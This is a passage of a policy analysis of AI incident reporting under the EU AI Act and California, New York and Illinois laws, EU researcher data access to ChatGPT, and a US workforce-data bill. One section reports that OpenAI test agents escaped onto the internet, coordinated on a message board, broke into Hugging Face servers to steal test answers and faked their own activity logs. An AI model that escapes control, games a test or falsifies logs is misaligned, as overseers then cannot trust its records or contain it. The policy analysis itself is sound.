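| Log and keep records: hiring, education, policing and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Log and keep records: regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* records that Articles 72 and 73 took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a regulator would struggle to show that Articles 72 and 73 cover any particular system, so in practice the two duties will probably start at the same time as the others. The Commission's final guidance on incident reports was due in August 2025 but had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the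 changes in 2026.

Many older systems will be exempt even then. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to the tool. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

### A hiring tool that starts rejecting one group

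Suppose that in January 2028 a software company in Vienna launches a tool that scores job applications, and a Dutch supermarket chain uses it. On 1 March an update makes the tool give low scores to applicants with Turkish surnames.

The software company holds the log because the tool runs on its servers. The log might contain the time, the software version, an application number and the score. Article 12 does not require it to contain applicants' ethnic origin, and without this information nobody can see the pattern in the log. The Omnibus allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

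Say the group sends the chain 100 applications a month, and 20 per cent of applicants normally get an interview. After the update, the group's rate falls to 5 per cent. Of the 95 rejected applicants, 80 would have been rejected anyway, so no individual can tell that anything is wrong. A company that compared groups every month would probably notice by early April. If the true rate were still 20 per cent, the monthly number of interviews would have a standard deviation of 4, so 5 interviews would be nearly four standard deviations below the expected 20.

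If nobody makes that comparison, the pattern will come to light only if someone complains. The chain has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so they will at least know that AI was involved, unlike the rejected applicant whom Stein and Dunlop had in mind. One applicant complains, and on 3 May the chain's staff find the pattern. They must immediately tell the software company and then the Dutch market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in the Netherlands.

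Ethnic discrimination in hiring breaches EU equality law, so this is a serious incident. The software company must send its own report to the Dutch authority, because the harm happened in the Netherlands. The deadline is 18 May, 78 days after the update. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but it must tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that could hide the cause. If the update had harmed applicants in enough other countries to count as a widespread infringement, the deadline would have been 5 May.

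The Dutch authority has to notify the Commission immediately, inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures within seven days. An equality body can then ask the authority for documents, and the authority can demand them from either company. Rejected applicants can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision, but the Act does not give them a right to read the incident report or require anyone to publish it.

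The companies must keep log entries for at least six months, so they may be free to delete the 1 March entries at the start of September. If the complaint had come in October, the entries from the first weeks of the fault might already have been gone.

### Incidents with general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

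The AI Office can demand the documents that the Act requires these companies to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that are part of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. For these systems, the Omnibus lets it inspect premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to retain data. A company that ignores a binding request can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. If the maker of such a model had also built the hiring tool, its report would have gone to the AI Office.

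In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, essentially to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A log is weak evidence if the system it describes can edit it, and Article 12 has no explicit rule against such editing.

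OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Under the definition of a serious incident, there might be nothing to report if engineers stopped the next group of escaped agents before they harmed anyone or anything, even though the failure inside the company was the same.

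*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The request suggests that the reporting duty does not give the Commission complete information.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

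- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a company loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not count deception during a test designed to provoke it.

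New York's RAISE Act uses largely the same definition, but applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
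| What becomes public | A yearly summary that names no company | A yearly report from the office |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives California's two deadlines for reporting incidents, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's. New York's shorter deadline will make little difference if few incidents meet the definition.

The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for a report, a Cal OES official told a hearing of state lawmakers on 10 August. Nobody had died or been hurt, which rules out two of the four categories. It is less clear whether the deception category applies. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into faking their logs, so the exception for tests may not apply. But the state would have to show that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES's reading is defensible, and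 it means the law did not require a report of one of the clearest warnings so far.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot check because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The yearly summary may not help much either, because there are so few frontier developers that Cal OES could reveal which one was involved by describing an incident in detail.

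*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more patient with SB 53, treating it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks what they claim. After a year, Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step", but they conclude that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports by urgency. They write mainly to guide the officials who carry out the law. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including one to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

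None of this would help the people the hiring tool rejected. Critics complain that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination (CalMatters, 2025). The Vienna company also would not count as a frontier developer.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company that reports no incidents has looked for any. How well this works will depend on what auditors are allowed to see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Companies should not be allowed to set such terms for audits required by law.

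### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after its release, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. That is only partly true. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone notices and reports

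Suppose one company reports six cases of discrimination by its hiring tool, which handled 3 million applications, and a competitor reports two cases by a tool that handled 200,000. The first tool has 2 reported cases per million applications and the second has 10, so the second tool's reported rate is five times as high even though it has fewer reports.

Suppose the first company finds 60 per cent of its cases because it checks carefully, and the second finds 10 per cent. The true numbers are then 10 and 20 cases, or about 3 and 100 per million. The second tool's rate is about 30 times as high as the first's, yet a regulator who saw only the reports would probably investigate the first.

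The same problem affects comparisons over time. If reports double in a year while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third.

A report of zero incidents is even harder to interpret. If a system has run n times without an incident, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 uses, the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. After 10 million, it is unlikely to be above 3 in 10 million, provided that someone would have noticed every incident. A regulator who doesn't know n can't tell which limit applies.

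According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, a report to Cal OES must explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to include the amount of use.

### Reporting harm or reporting all the time

One good reason to ask for reports only when something goes wrong is that the regulator then receives personal data only about the people in that incident. A continuous feed from the hiring tool would include data on thousands of applicants who had no complaint, and it might have to include their ethnic origin to reveal bias.

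Reporting by exception also takes less work, for regulators as well as companies. Many EU countries would have nobody ready to read a constant stream of data. EU countries had to name their market surveillance authorities by August 2025. A year later, only a few had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The case for continuous data is that some harm never produces an incident anyone would recognise. The hiring tool wrongly rejected about 15 people a month, and each received an ordinary rejection. Only a regular comparison of all applicants could have revealed the fault early.

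Companies could make that comparison without sending regulators any applications. The provider could report monthly totals, such as the number of applications and the share of each group that got an interview, and leave out groups so small that the figures could identify people. For other services, the number of requests and the number of suspected incidents would often be enough. Companies should send these figures even in months without an incident, since that is when the regulator most needs to know how much the system was used. The logs already contain much of the needed data, so the extra cost would be modest, except where a company has to collect sensitive data to compare groups.

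The figures would also have to be comparable. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act lacks a clear technical basis for passing evidence from companies to regulators on a large scale. It proposes standard test environments that would produce evidence in a consistent form. Its model is theoretical, but the decision to make the monitoring template voluntary strengthens its argument. Test environments would not provide all the missing evidence, because they cannot show how much people use a system after its release.

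Researchers may see little of this data, because the Omnibus allows the AI Office to use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Clark and claffy found this kind of restriction in internet regulation.

### Proposals to widen the duties

In the US Congress, the FRONTIER bill would require reports within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill has four triggers for a report, three of which do not require any harm. The bill could therefore cover an escape like the one at OpenAI even if the agents had done no damage. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have a government watchdog check each year whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

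Faster reports are useful only if someone can act on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for having no emergency response. The group wants federal experts to have the legal authority to plan for a catastrophic risk and respond to it.

According to Uuk, campaigners and several researchers have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' statements, including about computing power and test results. OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53, although it opposed the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

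In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed extending disclosure beyond incidents to how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Outsiders have almost no other way to measure this use.

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But officials need figures to check the company's conclusions in these summaries. Useful figures would include the share of code changes that AI makes without human review and the share of research computing that AI agents control. Both could reveal a company's research methods to competitors, so there is a good case for giving them to a regulator in confidence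 and publishing only industry-wide totals.

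## Researchers' right to data from ChatGPT under EU law

The AI Act's logs and incident reports go to regulators, and independent researchers have no right to see them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), lets researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The DSA's strictest rules will also apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

### The German election request

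In summer 2024, AlgorithmWatch tested how well AI models from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI answered questions about that September's state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. It wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, and collected 598,717 answers. Its *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that about 14 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot got about 5 to 10 per cent wrong when it answered at all.

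The researchers had made up the questions, so they didn't know how many voters asked anything similar. Marsh, who worked on the study, points out that a harmful answer matters little if nobody sends the prompt that triggers it. A prompt that triggers a harmful answer one time in a hundred could be a serious risk if millions of people send it.

AlgorithmWatch therefore asked all three companies for counts of election terms in prompts, but only Microsoft worked with the researchers. Microsoft's monthly keyword counts showed 2,000 to 4,000 election-related prompts per state in August and more than 6,000 per state in September. The company also provided some figures for the four days around each election. Google expressed interest, but Marsh considered even Microsoft's limited data better than the discussions with Google.

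The counts allow a rough estimate of harm. By the end of the study, Copilot was blocking about 80 per cent of the researchers' election questions. If it blocked the same share of 6,000 real prompts and got 5 to 10 per cent of the rest wrong, it gave 60 to 120 wrong answers in one state that month. But it blocked some kinds of question about parties and candidates only 2 per cent of the time. If voters mostly asked those, it gave about 300 to 600 wrong answers. Microsoft's data did not show what people wanted to know, so nobody could tell which estimate was closer.

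Monthly counts also didn't show whether people asked before or after the vote. Thuringia and Saxony voted on the first day of September, so their September figures combine questions from people about to vote with four weeks of questions about the result. In Brandenburg, most of the month came before the vote. The four-day figures had clear spikes, but AlgorithmWatch still couldn't tell whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up who had won. Daily counts would have helped separate the two.

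Data from a similar request about the 2025 federal election contained many more prompts mentioning the far-right AfD than any other party. Without their context, these prompts aren't evidence of support, because opponents, journalists and students ask about the party too.

AlgorithmWatch modelled its 2024 request on Article 40 of the DSA. The detailed rules for using that article did not yet exist, and the Commission had not brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules.

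### How ChatGPT came to count as a search engine

The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026). The threshold is 45 million people. Search engines must publish their average number of monthly users at least every six months, and OpenAI does so for ChatGPT search, which looks up information on the web.

| Figure for ChatGPT search | Average monthly users in the EU |
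|---|---|
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Figure at the time of designation | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first figure comes from Search Engine Land and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which warns against using that figure for any other purpose.

ChatGPT search was therefore far above the threshold for months before the Commission acted. Part of the difficulty was that the EU wrote the DSA before chatbots became popular, and lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the legal definition, which covers a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. An answer written by a model can meet the second condition.

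On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms and search engines. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

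### Chats that do not search the web

ChatGPT answers many questions without looking anything up, and it is unclear how far the designation covers those answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversation. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

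Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see more room for a broad reading. The designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess risks from the service and its "related systems". They argue that these could include the chat function. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims powers to investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is one of them.

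Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had gone further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it is offline, because a model trained on much of the internet can answer open questions from what it has stored. This describes users' behaviour well, since many people don't care where an answer comes from, but it is weaker as a reading of the law, because a model that answers from its parameters doesn't search any websites. The DSA's rule for counting users also refers to information that a search engine has "indexed", which Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge is a difficulty.

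The "related systems" argument seems stronger because the two functions are hard to separate. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46 per cent of prompts. If each prompt had an independent 46 per cent chance, only about 2 per cent of five-prompt conversations would use search for every prompt. Prompts in a conversation are related, so the true share is probably higher, but a researcher who received only the searches would still get many incomplete conversations. In Stan's example, the missing part is more likely to influence a vote than the part the researcher would receive.

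Lorente and Gardhouse also wanted the EU to treat ChatGPT partly as a platform, since users can build and share their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. Stan objects that platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and that a chatbot's answers are not uploads. The classification matters less for access to data, because Article 40 applies equally to very large platforms and very large search engines.

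### What Article 40 allows

Article 40 has separate rules for regulators, vetted researchers and researchers who need only public data. Vetted researchers are those a regulator has approved to request a large platform's internal data for a particular project.

The Commission and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can demand the data they need to check whether OpenAI complies with the DSA. Ireland is involved because OpenAI's EU business is based there. The regulators can also require OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. They may use the data only to check compliance. The DSA also gives researchers separate access.

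**Vetted researchers.** A delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, made this part of Article 40 usable from 29 October 2025. For ChatGPT, a request would go through four steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU online portal. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit group as well as a university, and be independent of commercial interests. They must disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
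2. Coimisiún na Meán decides. A researcher in Berlin can apply through the German regulator instead, but that regulator gives only a first assessment. The delegated act allows 80 working days for the decision.
3. If it approves, Coimisiún na Meán sends OpenAI a request with a deadline. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. The regulator has another 15 days to decide, and OpenAI can ask for mediation if it still disagrees.
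4. The researcher gets access in the form the regulator has chosen. For sensitive data this can be a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse the data without being able to copy it out freely.

OpenAI therefore cannot choose who studies ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic chose the teams for its Claude pilot. OpenAI also cannot have a request changed because it dislikes the research question, since that is not one of the two grounds for a change. If OpenAI believes that chats without a web search fall outside the designation, it would probably have to persuade the Irish regulator or go to court.

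The delegated act also requires companies to publish an overview of the data they hold and to give researchers documentation such as codebooks, which explain what each field means. This would have helped AlgorithmWatch in 2024, when it had to guess which keywords to request. Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by asking for access to a sample of conversations in a secure environment instead of a finished table. They could then test one definition of an election question, find its mistakes and try another without applying again.

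The procedure is slow for anyone studying an election. A researcher who applies on 4 January 2027 could wait until late April for a decision, and France is due to elect a president that month. Any dispute with OpenAI would add weeks. The results could still show what voters asked and help regulators prepare for the next election, but they would come too late to correct a false answer spreading during the campaign.

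**Public data.** Researchers who need only data that anyone can see on a service's website or app don't have to use this procedure. Non-profit groups qualify, but researchers must be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. Companies must give access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. This works well for public posts on a social network, but a ChatGPT conversation is normally visible only to the person who had it, so public data reveals little about what people ask. The right may cover custom GPTs that anyone can open. OpenAI must separately publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows.

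### How requests have fared so far

According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, threaten the variety of news media by taking visitors away from news sites. Research cited by Lorente and Gardhouse found that people who see a summary are almost half as likely to click on a link as people who do not. Google's internal data could show which sites lose those clicks and on which subjects.

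The study is a useful precedent for ChatGPT because AI Overviews also generate answers from web pages. But it is a simpler case, because Google Search has been under the strictest rules since 2023 and a search followed by a click reveals less about a person than a long conversation.

The Commission's main enforcement cases over data access concern public data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly by banning automated collection. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data.

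The Commission's fine against X shows that it takes the right seriously, but the case took two years from the opening of formal proceedings. A company could therefore keep researchers away from data on one election and be fined only much later. A company also has stronger arguments for caution about sharing private conversations than public posts, so disputes over ChatGPT's data could take even longer.

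### A public trends service

Marsh proposes a service for AI modelled on Google Trends, a free website that shows how interest in a search term changes. Researchers designing a study could first use it to find out what people ask, and journalists could use it without applying to a regulator. He wants the data to be up to date and detailed enough to measure trends without compromising users' privacy.

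Google Trends uses a sample of searches because processing all of them would take too long. Google says it can show results within minutes of an event. For each period and place, it divides the number of searches for a term by the total number of searches, then scales the results from 0 to 100. *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026) notes that 100 marks a term's highest point in the chosen period, and that the service doesn't publish search volumes. Terms that very few people search for appear as 0.

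The table illustrates this method with invented figures for one German state. One group of prompts is about how to vote by post, and the other is about a rumour that officials are throwing postal votes away.

| Week | All prompts | Postal voting | Its index | Rumour | Its index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 50 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,250,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
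| 4 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 32 | 100 |

In week 3, postal voting accounts for 1,000 of 1,250,000 prompts, or 0.08 per cent. This is its highest share, so the index is set to 100. In week 4, the number of prompts about postal voting is the same, but people ask more about other things, so the share falls to 0.05 per cent and the index to about 63 (0.05 / 0.08 × 100). A reader might wrongly conclude that fewer people were asking about postal voting.

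The index clearly shows that the rumour is growing, but 32 prompts and 1,000 prompts can both appear as 100. If the reader puts both subjects on the same chart, the rumour reaches only 2 on the shared scale in week 4 and looks trivial.

A rule that hides rare terms delays the warning. If the service showed only subjects that at least 20 people had raised, the rumour would not appear until week 4. A random sample of one prompt in a hundred could also hide the rumour, since it would have about a 72 per cent chance (0.99^32) of missing all 32 prompts about it. The sample would include about ten of the 1,000 prompts about postal voting, so an estimate of that total would have a random error of roughly 30 per cent. A trends service for small places or new rumours would need to count every prompt, or at least a much larger share.

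Past figures can also change. If postal voting reached a share of 0.16 per cent in week 5, its index for week 3 would drop from 100 to 50. Google's website rescales the data with every request, but Google (2025) introduced a programming interface that keeps the scale consistent, so users can combine data from several requests. A service for AI should keep its scale consistent from the start.

Even if the index had a fixed scale, researchers could not use it alone to answer the question that led Marsh to propose the service. If 1 per cent of answers to a prompt are harmful, 5 million uses produce 50,000 harmful answers and 500 uses produce five, but the index could be 100 in both cases. OpenAI could also publish broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 prompts a week, and these would reveal much less than exact counts.

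### Counting subjects in conversations

Search queries usually contain a word that identifies their subject, but messages in a conversation may not. Someone who has been given a list of parties might ask "which of them would suit me?", and a keyword count would miss it. A language model can identify the subject from the earlier messages, as the models behind the companies' own usage statistics do, but when a subject is rare, the messages wrongly assigned to it can outnumber those that are about it.

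Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about postal voting. A model recognises all of these but also wrongly labels one in every 1,000 other conversations as being about postal voting. It then finds one real case and about ten false ones in every 10,000 conversations. If real interest doubles, the count rises only from 11 to 12, and the index from 92 to 100. Keywords would work better for rare subjects with distinctive names, and a model for broad subjects such as health. The service should state which method it used for each subject.

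Researchers have built partial substitutes from volunteers' data. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel in the United States to measure how the share of each of 28 subjects changed from week to week between July 2025 and June 2026. Questions about schoolwork rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break. About one conversation in ten is mainly about health. The panel is large enough to measure subjects that common, but it provides about 65,000 conversations a week, so a subject that comes up in one conversation in 10,000 would appear only six or seven times a week.

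Marketers want the same information. Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, complains that companies can only guess how often people ask AI assistants about their products. Google and Bing, by contrast, give advertisers the number of searches for a keyword. A public service would help marketers as well as researchers. That might make it easier to fund, but it would also give more people a reason to manipulate it.

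### Objections

A trends service would pose a smaller privacy risk than the length of the conversations suggests, because it would publish counts and no text. Fixed lists of subjects also reveal less than the free-text summaries that Annamalai and colleagues attacked. The main danger is that someone searches for a neighbour or former partner by name to see whether others are discussing that person. The service could prevent most of this by refusing the names of private individuals and by counting users instead of prompts, since one user can send 50 prompts about the same person.

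Vetted research raises a harder privacy question because the users did not volunteer their conversations, as donors do. A secure environment stops researchers from taking conversations away, but they can still read about a stranger's illness. Access must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out reading thousands of chats when counts would be enough. A team could run its classifier over a large sample inside the secure environment and read only a few hundred conversations to check the labels, a check nobody could make in Anthropic's pilot.

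Trade secrets are a weaker objection to a trends service, since an index hides total volume. Google has published Trends for years while competing for advertisers. The EU has also decided that competition can justify sharing far more. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports on binding rules that require Google to give anonymised search data to eligible rivals, including AI chatbots that search the web. OpenAI would have a stronger case for keeping daily volumes by industry or customer confidential. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that safeguards for trade secrets apply to researchers' requests. These need not block access, because Article 40 requires OpenAI to suggest another way to provide suitable data if it raises this objection.

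Advertising may weaken the secrecy argument further. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. If it ever tells advertisers how many people ask about running shoes, it will be hard to justify refusing researchers similar figures on topics such as postal voting.

Manipulation is a serious problem for small subjects. In the example above, someone with 1,000 accounts could send one prompt about the rumour from each in week 4. The total would rise from 32 to 1,032, slightly more than the total for postal voting, and news reports that the rumour was "trending" could then spread it. Google Trends ignores repeated searches by the same person over a short time, but that does not stop someone who controls many accounts. OpenAI could exclude new or automated accounts and wait a day before publishing to allow time to remove suspicious activity.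 Even with that delay, the data would be far better for election research than Microsoft's monthly counts.

The legal limits are harder to overcome. Vetted researchers may request data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors, or how well companies reduce those risks. Questions about election misinformation clearly qualify. METR's question about how much time coding agents save would not, and neither would a study of which industries use ChatGPT, unless researchers could connect it to one of these risks. The right also does not cover Claude, which the Commission had not designated by the end of August 2026. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* tracks political use of Claude by US state, but it relies on data that Anthropic chose to release and could stop releasing.

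Article 40 doesn't require OpenAI to build a public trends service either. It gives researchers a right to data for a particular project. However, vetted researchers must publish their results, so a team could request data for a project that published its findings as it went along. It could ask for daily counts for about 50 election subjects in one EU country, beginning three months before a vote. If the team applied early enough, Coimisiún na Meán could settle the privacy rules before the campaign started. Such a project would test most of Marsh's idea without a new law.

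## A US plan to collect usage statistics from AI companies

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, so American researchers depend on what AI companies choose to publish. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) would let AI companies voluntarily send the Department of Labor aggregate data on how people use their services. The department would combine the figures and publish the results.

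Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Workforce Transparency Act on 30 April 2026. Warner's office lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters in *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026). The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour, and the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us showed no further action as of July on its page *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

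### What the bill would collect

Anyone who develops, deploys or offers an AI system to consumers or businesses could submit data about it, unless it is a research system, a narrow technical tool or a system that a company built mainly for its own use. Large customers that use AI under a negotiated contract could also submit data. For example, an airline with such a contract could report its own use, but the conversations of a baker with an ordinary subscription could be counted only in the provider's figures.

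The bill lists four kinds of data, which companies would supply as far as is "reasonably feasible":

- how interactions divide among broad tasks, such as writing, coding and translation
- how that division varies by state or metropolitan area
- how it varies by adult age range
- how it changes over time

Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts expect AI to change people's tasks more than to cause mass unemployment, so tasks are a sensible place to start. But the plan's list of statistics omits industry, occupation, and whether the use was for work or personal, so "writing" could mean an insurance report or a wedding speech.

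The bill's list also omits the total number of interactions, which the department would need to combine companies' figures. Suppose coding makes up 50 per cent of 900 million interactions at one company and 10 per cent of 100 million at another. Coding's share of the combined total is 46 per cent, but an official who had only the two percentages might average them and get 30 per cent. Companies could send totals as well, since the list is not exhaustive, but the bill does not call for them.

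Companies would have to aggregate and de-identify the data before sending them, so the department would never receive conversations. They could not submit personal data, trade secrets or performance data about a particular employer or customer. Members of the public could not obtain the submissions through freedom of information requests, and the published database could not attribute any figure to a particular company.

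Hiding each company's figures would be difficult with so few large providers. If only two companies submitted data and the department published their combined count of translation requests in Ohio, each could subtract its own count to learn its competitor's. With three companies, two would have to cooperate to work out the third's count. But if one of the three had 95 per cent of the market, the total would be close to that company's own figure. The department would therefore have to withhold some results, much as publishers withhold counts of very small groups of users.

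The bill also excludes anything that a provider "has contractually defined as confidential", so a provider could widen the exclusion through its customer contracts. Contracts with businesses often promise confidentiality, and labour economists most need data on business use. Google's ATLAS has the same gap.

The Department of Labor's Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US unemployment rate, would run the scheme with the Census Bureau. The department would have 180 days after enactment to issue privacy rules and non-binding guidance on formats and task categories. It would have to report to Congress every year, but the bill sets no timetable for updating the public database.

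According to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, the department could seek a court order against a company that knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data. But the bill sets no fine. It also gives officials no power to inspect the records behind a submission, so they would struggle to prove that a company had misled them.

### The 91-day rule

All data in a submission would have to be at least 91 days (13 weeks) old. Neither the bill nor the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, gives a reason. The most likely purpose is to protect commercial secrets. A jump in the use of one company's AI for coding could show competitors that its new model was succeeding, but this information would be less useful to them three months later. The delay would also give companies time to correct mistakes.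 It would do much less to protect users' privacy, because a figure that reveals someone's job search in a small town may still harm that person three months later.

A company that submits its figures every quarter could send those for January to March on 30 June. If BLS then took 60 days to check and combine them, it would publish on 29 August, when the newest data would be five months old and the oldest eight.

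OpenAI released its September 2026 figures on 26 October, but under the bill it could not submit them until 30 December. Officials could download them from OpenAI's website in the meantime. Budd said in the bill's press release that policymakers need "real-time data", but the bill could not provide it under the 91-day rule.

A few months' delay would do little harm to decisions about school courses or retraining programmes, which take years to have an effect. It would matter more to an economist trying to explain a sudden fall in hiring. BLS normally publishes its March employment figures in early April, so the economist would know about lost jobs months before seeing whether AI use had changed. Congress could keep the 91-day delay as an option for companies that want the protection and let others submit sooner. Figures that a company has already published are no longer secret, so they don't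 need the delay.

The bill would also let each company include two years of older data in its first submission, which would help analysts see how use had changed before the scheme began.

### What researchers can learn from surveys

Other bills would collect information from employers and workers instead. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March 2026, before Warner and Budd introduced theirs.

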